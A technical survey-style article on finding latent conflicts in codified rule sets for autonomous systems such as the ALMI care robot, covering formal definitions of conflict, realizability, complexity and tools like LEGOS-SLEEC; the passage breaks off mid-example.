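# Detecting latent conflicts in codified rule sets before deployment

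## When rules leave no way to comply

A codified rule set is a body of rules in a fixed written form, such as a traffic code, a contract or a robot's operating policy. Under some rule sets, situations can arise in which every available action breaks a rule, even though each rule looks reasonable on its own. Such a situation is a latent conflict until someone meets it in practice. People may get past it with common sense, but a machine that treats the rules as binding cannot, unless its designers gave it a way to handle conflicts. Software engineers, logicians and lawyers have therefore built methods that search a rule set for conflicts before a system goes into use.

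The rules for the care robot ALMI are a small enough example to work through by hand. ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a prototype mobile robot with an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) lists three of its rules. R1 concerns mealtimes. R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires a call within 4 minutes when someone is lying on the floor, but if that person does not assent, it forbids a call for 4 minutes. The ban in R3 protects the person's autonomy.

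Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 forbids a call until minute 4. At minute 1 the smoke detector sounds, and R2 requires a call between minutes 1 and 3. The ban covers that whole period, so the robot must break one of the two rules. If the alarm had sounded at minute 3, the robot would have had until minute 5 to call, and a call just after minute 4 would have satisfied both rules.

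| Smoke alarm at minute | R2 requires a call between minutes | Time left under a 4-minute ban | Time left under a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | none | all of it |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | after 4, up to 5 | all of it |

In general, the robot cannot comply when the required window lies wholly inside the forbidden one. Let the ban start at time *b* and last *F* minutes, and let the alarm sound at time *a* and allow *D* minutes for the call. No compliant call exists when *b* ≤ *a* and *a* + *D* ≤ *b* + *F*. If the windows overlap only partly, the robot can call during the part of the required window that falls outside the ban. The conflict is therefore possible only if *D* ≤ *F*, and the alarm times that cause it span *F* − *D* minutes. For ALMI that is 4 − 2 = 2 minutes, so any alarm from the fall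 through minute 2 leaves the robot no way to comply. Both end points count because *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines "within *t*" in this rule language as a closed interval, which includes its first and last instant.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. A 2-minute window cannot fit inside a 1-minute ban, so whenever the alarm follows the fall, the robot has at least a minute in which it may call. Any ban shorter than 2 minutes would work. They give the original ban as 4 minutes in their table of rules but as 3 minutes in the text that proposes the repair. The calculation here uses the table's figure; with a 3-minute ban, the robot would be unable to comply only for alarms in the first minute, and the same repair would work. The drawback is that a person who refuses help would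 get one minute of protection instead of four after every fall, even when there is no fire. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgment that calculation cannot settle.

The order of events also matters. Suppose the smoke detector sounds first. The robot has 2 minutes to make the call that R2 requires, so it finishes something else. Ninety seconds later, the person falls and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to call, and even the shortened ban lasts a minute. It has broken no rule so far, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. The repaired rules therefore leave a way to comply, but only if the robot calls before the fall, without knowing that one is coming. A formal definition of conflict has to specify whether such cases count.

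### The vocabulary

A rule, which much of the literature calls a norm, requires an action (an obligation), forbids it (a prohibition) or allows it (a permission) under given conditions. R2 is an obligation, and R3 is an obligation that becomes a prohibition when the person does not assent.

Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, surveyed methods for finding and resolving conflicts between norms in systems where several software agents, often built by different people, share an environment. They define a conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. In one of the survey's examples, one regulation forbids eating with the fingers and another permits it for asparagus. The two seem to conflict, but a diner who uses a fork breaks neither, because nobody has to make use of a permission. The survey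 describes a test that accounts for this by stating what obeying each norm would involve and checking whether all the statements can be true together. An obligation to do *p* yields the statement "*p* is done", but a permission yields no statement, so under this test a permission and a prohibition indicate at most a possible conflict.

Many of the surveyed methods still report such pairs, and some report any overlap between rules. One such method uses a rescue scenario in which one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor on a grid with *x* between 10 and 50 and *y* between 5 and 45, while another forbids placing it with *x* between 5 and 60 and *y* between 15 and 40. The method flags the shared area, but if any position in the required range will do, the agent can choose *y* = 10 and obey both norms. The flag is a useful warning, but it does not prove that there is no compliant action, meaning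 an action, or a course of action over time, that breaks none of the rules in force.

Before a program can check rules, someone has to write an encoding of them in a formal language. ALMI's rules use SLEEC, a language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it is meant to express. Its syntax is close to English, and each rule requires a response when a trigger occurs, within a time limit if necessary. The same rules can also be encoded in other ways, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic. Any encoding can mention only what its vocabulary contains. ALMI's vocabulary has events, which happen at an instant, such as a fall or a smoke alarm, and measures, which the robot reads when it needs them, such as whether the person assents.

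An "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels what a rule requires or replaces it with something else. For example, R1 requires the robot to tell the user about a meal within 10 minutes unless the user is busy, in which case it must remind the user later. If a defeater names no replacement, the rule stops applying. A priority, by contrast, is a stated order between rules, such as R2 overriding R3, and has an effect only when those rules conflict.

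A trace is a timed sequence of events and measured conditions that represents one possible history. "Fall at minute 0, no assent, alarm at minute 1, call at minute 2" is a trace, and it breaks R3. If the call comes at minute 5 instead, the trace breaks R2. To establish a conflict, a checker has to rule out every possible time for the call. It can do this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. Here they cannot, because the call would have to come between minutes 1 and 3 and also outside the range from minute 0 to minute 4. The fall, the refusal and the alarm at minute 1 then form a witness, a concrete situation that proves the conflict exists and that a nurse or a lawyer can read without knowing any logic.

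### Violations, redundant rules and gaps

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI that lets the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. In the trace their verification tool returned, the robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls. Five ticks of the model's clock pass before the robot has dropped the task, obtained assent and called, which is more than the 4 minutes that R3 allows. A robot that dropped the task sooner would have obeyed R3, so this violation is a fault in behaviour that the engineers can fix by changing the robot. In the smoke-alarm case, no change to the robot helps once the fall and the alarm have happened, so somebody has to change the rules.

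Redundant rules are less harmful because they don't prevent compliance. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that helps patients dress. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the patient is underdressed. Two more rules require it to signal at once that the curtains will open, with the same exception, and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A robot that obeys these two rules also obeys the first, so deleting the first changes nothing. If the 20-minute limit were 40 minutes, the first rule would matter again. The main harm of redundant rules is a longer list for people to review.

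The first curtain rule also contains a gap. Its defeater removes the duty to open the curtains on an underdressed patient but doesn't prohibit opening them, so a robot that opens them anyway breaks no rule. Feng and colleagues class this as insufficiency, meaning that the rules permit behaviour they were meant to prevent. A search for latent conflicts will miss the gap because it looks for cases where the robot has no lawful action, and here the robot has more lawful actions than it should.

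Rules can also forbid too much without contradicting one another. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the original R3 treats someone who lies unresponsive on the floor like someone who refuses help. The robot can comply by doing nothing. The ban lapses after 4 minutes, but even then R3 does not require a call. Calinescu and colleagues found this problem with a second kind of check, which compares the rules with the system's purpose. Their remedy applies the ban only when the person is responsive, so the engineers must give the robot a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

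### Before deployment or while the system runs

Designers can find the smoke-alarm clash with a static check, which analyzes the rules before the system runs, and then rewrite R3. Or they can equip the robot to resolve the clash when it arises. Santos and colleagues classify the literature by these two approaches, with the papers split about evenly between them.

Most methods for resolving a conflict, at either stage, rank the norms. Three old legal principles recur in the survey, giving priority to the more recent norm, the more specific norm, or the norm from the higher authority. They would not help ALMI much. Recency can't rank R2 and R3 if they came into force together. Neither rule is a special case of the other, since one is about smoke and the other about falls. Authority might favour the fire rule, but only if somebody has recorded where each rule came from. The alternative is to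 narrow one of the norms. In another of the survey's examples, an agent must deploy something at a position between 8 and 10 and must not deploy it anywhere from 5 up to 10, and the method narrows one range until the two no longer overlap. Shortening R3's ban is the same operation, carried out in advance.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is a recent example of work on handling rules at runtime. A model of a firefighting drone from the research group GSSI Robotics contains two rules that conflict at runtime, one requiring the drone to go home and the other forbidding it. Comments in the code describe conflicts of this kind as inconsistent updates, in which two rules try to write different values to the same place in one step of the machine. In the listing, someone had already resolved the conflict by switching off the prohibition and leaving the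 rule that sends the drone home active.

A good part of the case for checking rules early is that a runtime priority works only for clashes its author foresaw. Calinescu and colleagues give ALMI a guardrail, software that blocks the emergency call when a responsive person refuses it but lets the call through if a smoke alarm is sounding. Writing that exception required thinking of a fall and a fire happening together. When a robot meets an unforeseen clash, it has two minutes or less to choose which rule to break, without the people entitled to make that choice, who are present when the rules are drafted. Feng and colleagues ran nine case studies in which ethicists, lawyers and engineers worked on the same rule sets, and they trace many clashes to these authors' different objectives and priorities. They add that even a single author can write conflicting rules when drawing on different norms.

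Rules that leave no way to comply also prevent verification, which means showing that a design obeys its requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a necessary prerequisite for verification. If the rules leave no compliant action in some situation, every design that can reach that situation fails, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault in the robot when the fault is in the rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a conflict in a patient-monitoring system. A patient's new consent settings take effect during outdoor tracking. The new settings rule out the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring vital signs, so the controller gets stuck. A checker reported the conflict and identified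 the two rules responsible while the system was still being specified. Designers can still cancel the project at that stage, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a positive outcome when no acceptable set of rules and abilities can be found.

Runtime handling is still necessary, partly because a static check cannot examine a rule that does not exist yet. Santos and colleagues describe agents that take on new norms as they sign contracts, and agents that lack the resources to keep commitments that had looked compatible. Calinescu and colleagues expect that in some cases an individual user's preferences will remain unknown until the robot is in the house.

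Static checks also differ in how many rules they examine together. Every detection method in the 2017 survey compares norms two at a time, but Santos and colleagues point out that some conflicts appear only when three or more are considered together. For example, a care robot might be required to give a pill at noon, to give that pill only with food, and to serve no food before one o'clock because of a blood test. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so a checker that compares them in pairs will find no conflict.

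## What a conflict is, formally, and how hard it is to rule out

After waiting ninety seconds to make its emergency call, the care robot could no longer avoid breaking a rule. Whether this counts as a fault in the rules depends on the definition of conflict. Definitions range from lenient to strict, and the strict ones can take far more computation to check.

### Joint satisfiability and the pairwise test

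The most lenient condition is joint satisfiability, which holds when at least one trace obeys every rule. Almost any pair of clashing conditional rules meets this condition. Take "when the smoke alarm sounds, call support" and "when the smoke alarm sounds, do not call support". Nobody can obey both when the alarm sounds, but every trace without an alarm obeys both. Logic treats "if *a* then *b*" as false only when *a* is true and *b* is false, so "if *a* then *b*" and "if *a* then not *b*" are together equivalent to "*a* never happens". A solver will therefore find the rules satisfiable by producing a trace without an alarm, but this doesn't help the robot, because it can't control whether the alarm sounds.

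Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, who formalized part of the German road traffic act, describe a better test in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022). The test flags two rules, "if *a* then *b*" and "if *c* then *d*", when *a* and *c* can hold together but *b* and *d* cannot. Suppose one rule requires a car to move forward when an ambulance behind it needs to pass, and another forbids crossing the stop line at a red light. The test flags this pair because an ambulance can arrive while the light is red, and a car waiting at the line cannot move forward without crossing it.

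Westhofen and colleagues call such a pair contradictory, and thus unsatisfiable, if neither rule has priority over the other. Strictly speaking, the two rules are still satisfiable in any situation where *a* or *c* is false. They contradict each other only if *a* and *c* are both assumed to hold, so a solver given the rules without that assumption will find no conflict.

The test must also account for timing. For the care robot ALMI, let *a* be a smoke alarm and *c* a fall without assent. A call can come within 2 minutes of the alarm and outside the 4 minutes after the fall, so *b* and *d* can hold together. A crude test that checks only this misses the conflict, which arises only for certain alarm times. A sound test first fixes the whole situation, including the times, and then checks whether any action satisfies both rules.

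### Vacuous and situational conflicts

Feng and colleagues define conflicts relative to the whole rule set. They start from the set of all traces that obey every rule, and call a rule vacuously conflicting if none of those traces triggers it. Their example comes from the robot that helps patients dress:

- r5: when a patient who is not underdressed asks for the curtains to be opened, open them within 30 minutes.
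- r8: when a patient asks for the curtains to be opened, do not open them within 40 minutes.

A request from a dressed patient triggers both rules, so the robot would have to open the curtains while they must stay closed. No lawful trace contains such a request, so r5 is vacuously conflicting. r8 is not, because a request from an underdressed patient triggers only r8, and the robot complies by leaving the curtains closed. To find conflicts of this kind, a checker adds the assumption that the rule's trigger occurs at least once and runs the solver again. Because the solver checks all the rules together, it also catches conflicts that arise only when three rules combine.

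ALMI's original rules contain no vacuous conflict between the fire rule and the fall rule, since a smoke alarm causes no trouble when nobody is on the floor. The problem arises only after a particular history. For such cases Feng and colleagues define a situational conflict, and they illustrate it with two other rules:

- r5′: when a patient who is not underdressed asks for the curtains to be opened, do not open them within 30 minutes.
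- r11: when the robot has called support, open the curtains within 40 minutes.

Suppose the robot calls support at minute 1, which gives it until minute 41 to open the curtains. It still hasn't opened them at minute 11, when the dressed patient makes a request. r5′ then forbids opening them from minute 11 through minute 41, so the robot can't meet its deadline without breaking r5′. If the request had come at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40, and the robot could still have opened the curtains at minute 41.

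A rule is situationally conflicting if some history ending at the moment the rule is triggered breaks no rules, but every continuation of it breaks at least one. The definition allows assumptions about future measurements, such as that the patient stays dressed, but not about future events, because the conflict must be shown to be inevitable whatever the robot does next. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case in which every history that triggers the rule has this property.

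Situational conflict has a different logical form from joint satisfiability and vacuous conflict, which both depend on whether a certain kind of trace exists. A solver can check that directly. To establish a situational conflict, the checker has to find a history and then prove that all of its infinitely many continuations fail.

Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, study a closely related condition called rt-consistency. A rule set meets it if every finite history that has broken no rule can continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. ALMI's repaired rules, with the ban shortened to 1 minute, fail this condition, because in the example of the delayed emergency call a violation becomes inevitable before any rule has been broken. Whoever writes the rules could fix this by requiring the robot to call as soon as the alarm has sounded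 and no ban is in force. Waiting ninety seconds would then break a rule, and the robot's designers would know what to change.

A conflict can be inevitable before any rule blocks another. Suppose that after a fall a robot must call for help within 5 minutes, must not call during the first 3, and must start a heart recording within 3 minutes. A fourth rule forbids calls for 5 minutes after a recording starts. The first two rules leave only minutes 3 to 5 for the call, and the ban covers that whole period whenever the recording starts within its 3-minute limit. Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive. Their method checks for obligations that are already blocked when a rule is triggered, so it would report this conflict only when the recording starts, although the conflict was already inevitable at the fall. Every situational conflict the method reports is real, but it does not find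 them all.

### Strategies without foresight

The definitions so far don't distinguish what the system controls from what the environment controls. A robot decides when to make a call, but the environment controls smoke and falls. Realizability accounts for this by treating compliance as a game. In *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023), the environment chooses the inputs at each step and the system then chooses its outputs. A strategy is a function that maps each finite sequence of inputs received to the system's next output. The rules are realizable if some strategy obeys all of them for every infinite sequence of inputs.

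ALMI's repaired rules pass this test if the person falls at most once. The robot can always avoid the ninety-second trap by calling as soon as the alarm sounds or, if a ban is in force, as soon as the ban ends. Without the limit on falls, a person who fell and refused help again every minute would keep the ban in force indefinitely. Realizability results nearly always depend on such assumptions about the environment. The rules r5′ and r11 are also realizable, since the robot can wait until no ban is in force, then call support and open the curtains at the same moment.

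Other rule sets can be obeyed in every possible future, but only by an agent that knows which future is coming. Suppose a clinic uses a robot to record consultations. One rule requires it to record the whole consultation if the patient signs a consent form, and another forbids any recording if the patient declines. The nurse brings the form at the end. The robot could comply if it knew the patient's answer in advance. But it has to decide in the first minute whether to record, and either choice breaks a rule if the patient gives the other answer, so no strategy guarantees compliance.

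The earlier checks miss this problem. The pairwise test finds nothing because signing and declining exclude each other, and each rule applies in some lawful trace. The rules are also rt-consistent because, until the patient answers, every lawful history can still end without a violation. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by having the nurse bring the form at the start.

A rule set can also be unrealizable for the simpler reason that no agent could satisfy it on some sequence of inputs, even knowing the sequence in advance. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes such sequences, called countertraces, as one way to explain to designers why no strategy exists. Feng and colleagues' curtain rules have a countertrace if we add their rule r9, which requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall.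 Suppose a dressed patient falls and asks for the curtains at minute 0, then asks again at minute 30. The robot must call support by minute 10 and therefore open the curtains by minute 50, but the two requests keep them shut through minute 60.

| Rules | Some trace obeys them all | Each rule can apply without a breach | Every lawful history can continue lawfully | A strategy exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
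| r5 and r8 | yes | no | no | no |
| r5′ and r11 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ALMI with a 1-minute ban and at most one fall | yes | yes | no | yes |
| r5′, r9 and r11 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Consent form at the end | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last two columns are independent, so a rule set can pass either test and fail the other. Jéron and colleagues place rt-consistency between mere existence and the game, but they are comparing the form of the questions, where rt-consistency involves one switch between "every" and "some" and the game involves one at each step. Realizability matters more to a team that both writes the rules and builds the robot, because the team can make sure the robot calls promptly. A regulator writing rules for robots that other people will build cannot count on prompt calls, and has more reason to worry about situational conflicts.

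Whether rules conflict can depend on what kind of numbers the encoding uses. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (2023) gives an example in which the system must choose a number greater than 1 and less than 2, which is possible with fractions but not with whole numbers. Similarly, a robot that must act after minute 1 and before minute 2 can comply if the encoding treats time as continuous, but not if it counts time in whole minutes.

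### What exceptions and priorities resolve

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the encoding includes the exceptions. A defeater narrows the condition under which a rule applies. Feng and colleagues translate "open the curtains unless the patient is underdressed" into a rule that applies only when the patient is not underdressed. If the defeater names a replacement, the translation produces two rules with mutually exclusive conditions. In the ambulance example, "do not cross at a red light unless an emergency vehicle needs to pass" no longer applies when the ambulance arrives, so the conditions *a* and *c* can't hold together and the pairwise test finds no conflict.

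When a rule has several defeaters, their order implicitly sets their priority. In SLEEC, the language of ALMI's rules, "do A, unless B, then do A′, unless C, then do A″" requires A″ if B and C are both true. Someone who adds an exception at the end of a sentence may not realise that it overrides the earlier ones.

SLEEC also has an "otherwise" clause, which states what to do if the first duty is not met. If the fire rule said "call support within 2 minutes, otherwise alert a neighbour at once", ALMI could respect the ban on calls, miss the deadline and alert the neighbour without breaking the rule. The drawback is that a robot also complies if it simply ignores the first duty and alerts the neighbour.

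Westhofen and colleagues sketch a priority scheme in which *b* follows when *a* and *c* both hold and "if *a* then *b*" ranks above "if *c* then *d*". An exception is a special case of priority in which *a* implies *c*, so the higher rule applies to a subset of the cases the lower one covers.

Priorities and defeaters can produce different behaviour. In SLEEC, a defeater applies only if its condition holds at the moment that triggers the rule. Suppose ALMI's original 4-minute ban had the defeater "unless the smoke alarm is sounding". If the person falls at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1, the defeater has no effect, because the alarm was silent at the time of the fall. The ban still conflicts with the fire rule, whereas giving the fire rule priority would resolve the conflict. Now suppose the alarm sounds first, the robot calls support at once, and the person then falls and refuses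 help while the alarm is still sounding. The defeater cancels the ban, although the robot has already done what the fire rule requires and could obey both rules. A priority that takes effect only in a real conflict would have left the person protected by the ban. But to apply it, the robot has to work out whether there is a conflict, which is difficult under the definitions above.

Some conflicts survive a priority scheme. If two clashing rules have equal rank, or nobody has ranked them, neither gives way. Cycles are harder to spot. Imagine a hospital robot that approaches a doorway under three rules:

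- A hospital-wide rule says to stop and wait when a patient is in the doorway.
- A recent ward rule says to keep moving when carrying urgent medicine.
- An older ward rule says to back away when a patient with a walking frame is in the doorway.

The hospital's rule overrides the rule on medicine because it comes from a higher authority. The rule on medicine overrides the rule on walking frames because it is more recent. The rule on walking frames overrides the hospital's rule because it is more specific. Each ranking follows an accepted legal principle, but when the robot arrives with urgent medicine and finds a patient with a walking frame in the doorway, all three rules apply and each is overridden by another. A checker that marks a conflict as resolved whenever the two rules have a ranking will miss this, so it must also check the rankings for cycles.

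### The cost of an answer

Theorists usually measure the difficulty of these questions for linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". Deciding whether some trace satisfies a set of LTL rules is known to be PSPACE-complete. This means a program can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

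Realizability is harder. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* repeats the classic result that it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the length of the rules. That is 256 for *n* = 3 and a 309-digit number for *n* = 10. Restricting the language only partly helps. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) considers rules that consist of a starting condition and a constraint linking each step to the next. Even these rules can describe a computer with limited memory in which two players take turns choosing its moves, which is enough to make the problem exponentially hard.

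When rules compare quantities, such as times, distances or doses, there may be no algorithm that can always determine whether they conflict. *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL* (2022) shows that whether realizability is decidable depends on which comparisons the rules may use. In some cases, including a restricted game on the integers with "less than" and "equals", the problem is no harder than for plain LTL. For unrestricted first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of a kind, even satisfiability is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every set of formulas.

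*Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) argues that designers cannot in practice guarantee in advance that norms will not conflict. It considers an online marketplace where software agents negotiate, pay and deliver, and where actions in one activity create obligations or prohibitions in another. In its example, a client called Jules pays £400 for 350 kg of copper, which obliges Rod, the warehouse manager, to confirm delivery to Jules. But the delivery activity already prohibits Rod from doing so.

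Gaertner and colleagues represent the marketplace as a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data move between places. Each activity is a place, each norm is a token, and each rule that creates or removes norms is a transition that moves tokens. Checking a snapshot for conflicts is easy, because a program only has to look in each place for a matching obligation and prohibition. Following the snapshot's automatic consequences is also easy. But once agents can act freely, the designer has to know whether any sequence of actions leads to a conflict. Gaertner and colleagues equate this with the reachability problem for Petri nets, which they describe as NP-complete, and conclude that nobody can hope to solve it in a reasonable time during design.

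Translating norms into Petri nets shows only that a method for solving Petri nets would also work for norms. Proving that norms are hard requires the opposite translation, from an arbitrary hard problem into a set of norms, which the paper does not give. The nets that come from real rules might all be easy. Gaertner and colleagues also cite a 1989 survey for the claim that the Petri net problem is NP-complete, which is wrong for unrestricted Petri nets, whose reachability problem is far harder. Their conclusion may well be right for the general case, but this argument doesn't prove it. They planned to look for families of norms, such as those whose nets contain no cycles, that could feasibly be checked at design time.

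Their own remedy works at runtime. When a new obligation overlaps with a general prohibition, their algorithm adds an exception to the prohibition. When the obligation clashes with a fully specific prohibition, the algorithm deletes the prohibition. This takes a single pass through the norms in force. In effect, obligations take priority over prohibitions, though they say a designer could reverse this order.

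The worst-case results describe how the effort grows for the hardest inputs, and a few dozen rules written by people are seldom that hard to check. Feng and colleagues analyzed nine rule sets of 15 to 39 rules each on a laptop, and every analysis took less than a minute. The analyses covered vacuous conflicts, redundancy and the situational conflicts their method can detect, but not realizability.

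Small rule sets can also be hard to check. Jéron and colleagues found that checking rt-consistency takes a lot of computation even on small examples, largely because of timers. A rule with a 30-minute limit needs a clock with 32 distinguishable values (0 to 30, and "more than 30"). Ten such rules have 32<sup>10</sup> combinations of clock values, about a million billion, although many of them may never occur. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since ten rules with long, overlapping time limits can be harder to check than a hundred rules without any.

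Checking the rules in small groups can reduce the work. A set of 39 rules has only 741 pairs and 9,139 triples. Jéron and colleagues examine a pairwise condition, partial consistency, as a substitute for rt-consistency that requires less computation, but the whole set may fail even if every pair passes. They also start with small batches and add further rules when a suspected conflict needs confirmation. There is some evidence that small groups are a good place to look, since each of the 20 situational conflicts that Feng and colleagues found involved only two or three rules. But their method misses transitive conflicts, which can involve a longer chain of rules, so we can't infer much from this count about how common larger conflicts are.

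## How a checker searches a rule set for conflicts

Two of ALMI's rules show how the main checkers work. R2 requires the care robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 forbids that call for 4 minutes when a person on the floor does not assent. One checker compares the two rules directly, another turns them into constraints on whole histories, and a third runs them side by side as small processes. All three find this conflict, but they differ in what else they report and what they miss.

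### Matching two norms

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, describe a way to compare norms that are already in force. Each norm names an agent, an action, and a start and end time. Details of the action can be variables, with limits on their values. Suppose ALMI's ban covered calls to anyone, not just to emergency support. After a fall at minute 0 and an alarm at minute 1, the two norms would be:

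- obligation: call(support), from minute 1 to minute 3
- prohibition: call(*X*), for any *X*, from minute 0 to minute 4

The check starts with unification, which looks for variable values that make two expressions identical. Here *X* = support works. If the prohibition were about opening curtains, no value would work and the check would end there. Next, a constraint solver collects the limits on the variables from both norms and tests whether any values satisfy all of them. Neither norm limits *X* here, so this step passes. Finally, the check compares when each norm is in force. Minutes 1 to 3 and minutes 0 to 4 overlap, so the method reports a conflict for *X* = support.

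The values show where the norms conflict, which helps with repairs. In the rescue scenario's sensor rules, the obligation and the prohibition overlap in a rectangle with *x* from 10 to 50 and *y* from 15 to 40. The method can cut this rectangle out of the prohibition, which leaves two strips, one with 5 ≤ *x* < 10 and one with 50 < *x* ≤ 60. Cutting can take a lot of computation, because a new norm that conflicts with *n* old ones that have *c* limits each can break into *c*<sup>*n*</sup> pieces, or nearly 10 million for ten old norms with five limits each.

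As with the sensor rules, the robot may be able to comply even when an obligation and a ban overlap. If ALMI's alarm sounds at minute 3, the two still overlap, so the method reports a conflict although the robot can call at minute 5. That call complies under the paper's definition, which requires one matching action for each obligation and none for any prohibition in force. For positions and similar values, an overlap would be a real conflict if the obligation demanded every value in its range. Vasconcelos and colleagues adopt that reading for simplicity, but add that obligations normally need only one value.

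The method leaves out conditional norms, which is a larger limitation for checks before deployment, although the paper sketches an extension. R2 and R3 both begin with "when", so the method can find their clash only after someone describes a situation with both a fall and an alarm. It doesn't search for such situations itself.

Unification also compares only the names of actions. In the rescue scenario, a commander must evacuate stranded workers, but helicopter flights are banned because of bad weather. "Evacuate" and "fly" do not match, so the basic check finds no conflict. The designers connect the two with a domain axiom, a statement that one action involves others. This one states that evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting them out. The method then applies the obligation to each of these actions and finds that flying is both required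 and banned.

The definition mistakenly passes on prohibitions in the same way. A ban on evacuating the workers does not forbid gathering intelligence about the area, but the method would report a conflict between that ban and a duty to gather that intelligence.

### Turning rules into constraints on events

Feng and colleagues built LEGOS-SLEEC, a checker that searches for situations in which rules conflict. It translates SLEEC rules into a form of first-order logic and passes them to the LEGOS solver.

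The translation starts by removing the defeaters, so R3 becomes one rule for a person who assents and another for a person who does not. The tool then represents every possible event as an object with a time and a switch that records whether the event is present in the solution. Another kind of object holds the value of every measure at one instant, and an added constraint prevents two different sets of values for the same instant. In this form, the rules are:

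- R2: for every alarm *a*, there is a call *c* with time(*a*) ≤ time(*c*) ≤ time(*a*) + 2.
- R3, without assent: for every fall *f* at which the person does not assent, there is no call *c* with time(*f*) ≤ time(*c*) ≤ time(*f*) + 4.

To check R2 for a vacuous conflict, the tool adds the fact that at least one alarm occurs. The solver can then satisfy all the constraints by placing an alarm and a call at minute 0, so R2 has no vacuous conflict.

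Now suppose a building manager, tired of false alarms, adds a rule that forbids emergency calls for 3 minutes after a smoke alarm. The solver again has to find a lawful history that contains a smoke alarm. R2 requires a call within 2 minutes of the alarm, but the new rule forbids calls throughout that time. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such history exists. The tool repeats this query for each rule.

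A checker is sound if every conflict it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real conflict. Feng and colleagues prove that a rule is vacuously conflicting exactly when this query is unsatisfiable, so their method is both sound and complete for vacuous conflicts. They also compared its results with those of AutoCheck, an earlier tool from the same group, and neither tool found a vacuous conflict in any of nine rule sets. This agreement is much weaker evidence than the proof, because both tools could have missed conflicts.

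The proof relies on a definition that considers only finite histories, so the result can be misleading when duties recur. Suppose a security robot must start charging between one and five hours after each patrol begins, and must start a patrol between one and five hours after each charge begins. The robot could comply forever, but every finite history that contains a patrol or a charge ends with a duty outstanding. The rules therefore count as vacuously conflicting, although nothing is wrong with them. A solver that builds histories one event at a time might also never finish checking them.

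### Active, forced and blocked duties

ALMI's actual clash is situational. A checker cannot try every continuation of a history one by one, so Feng and colleagues instead look for a moment when a rule has just been triggered and its response is already impossible.

The checker sorts the duties that a history has created. A duty is active if it has been triggered but not yet fulfilled or violated. An active duty is forced if the robot has no alternative left to fulfilling it, such as an "otherwise" clause. A duty is blocked if a forced duty of the opposite kind makes it impossible to fulfil.

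In the usual example, the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the ban on calls is active until minute 4. The ban has no alternative, so it is also forced. The alarm at minute 1 creates a duty to call by minute 3. The checker compares the two end times and finds that the ban ends after the call is due, so the duty to call is blocked at the moment R2 is triggered, and the checker reports a conflict. With an alarm at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5 and the ban ends first, so the checker reports nothing and avoids the false report that the overlap test produced.

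Comparing end times is enough because every ban in SLEEC runs without a break from its trigger to its end. If several bans on the same event are active, only the one that ends last matters. A language that allowed "no calls between minutes 2 and 3 or between minutes 5 and 6" would need a more complicated test.

The test also applies in the reverse case, when a ban begins while a duty is pending. Under ALMI's repaired rules, this happens when the robot delays its call for ninety seconds and the person then falls and refuses help. The new ban ends after the call is due, so the ban is blocked and the tool would still report a conflict.

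"Otherwise" clauses complicate the calculation. If R2 allowed the robot to alert a neighbour instead, the duty to call would be forced only if the duty to alert the neighbour were blocked. That may depend on whether some third duty is forced, which may in turn depend on the call. Writing out all these dependencies in advance would make the formula grow exponentially, so the solver expands them only as needed.

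### The conflicts this test misses

Feng and colleagues prove that a blocked response always means a real situational conflict, so the test is sound. It is not complete, because it misses transitive conflicts. Their appendix gives an example with four rules about abstract events. With concrete events in their place, the rules could be:

- G1: when the patient asks for water, serve it within 5 minutes.
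- G2: when the robot applies mouth gel, do not serve water within 4 minutes.
- G3: when the nurse orders mouth gel, apply it within 3 minutes.
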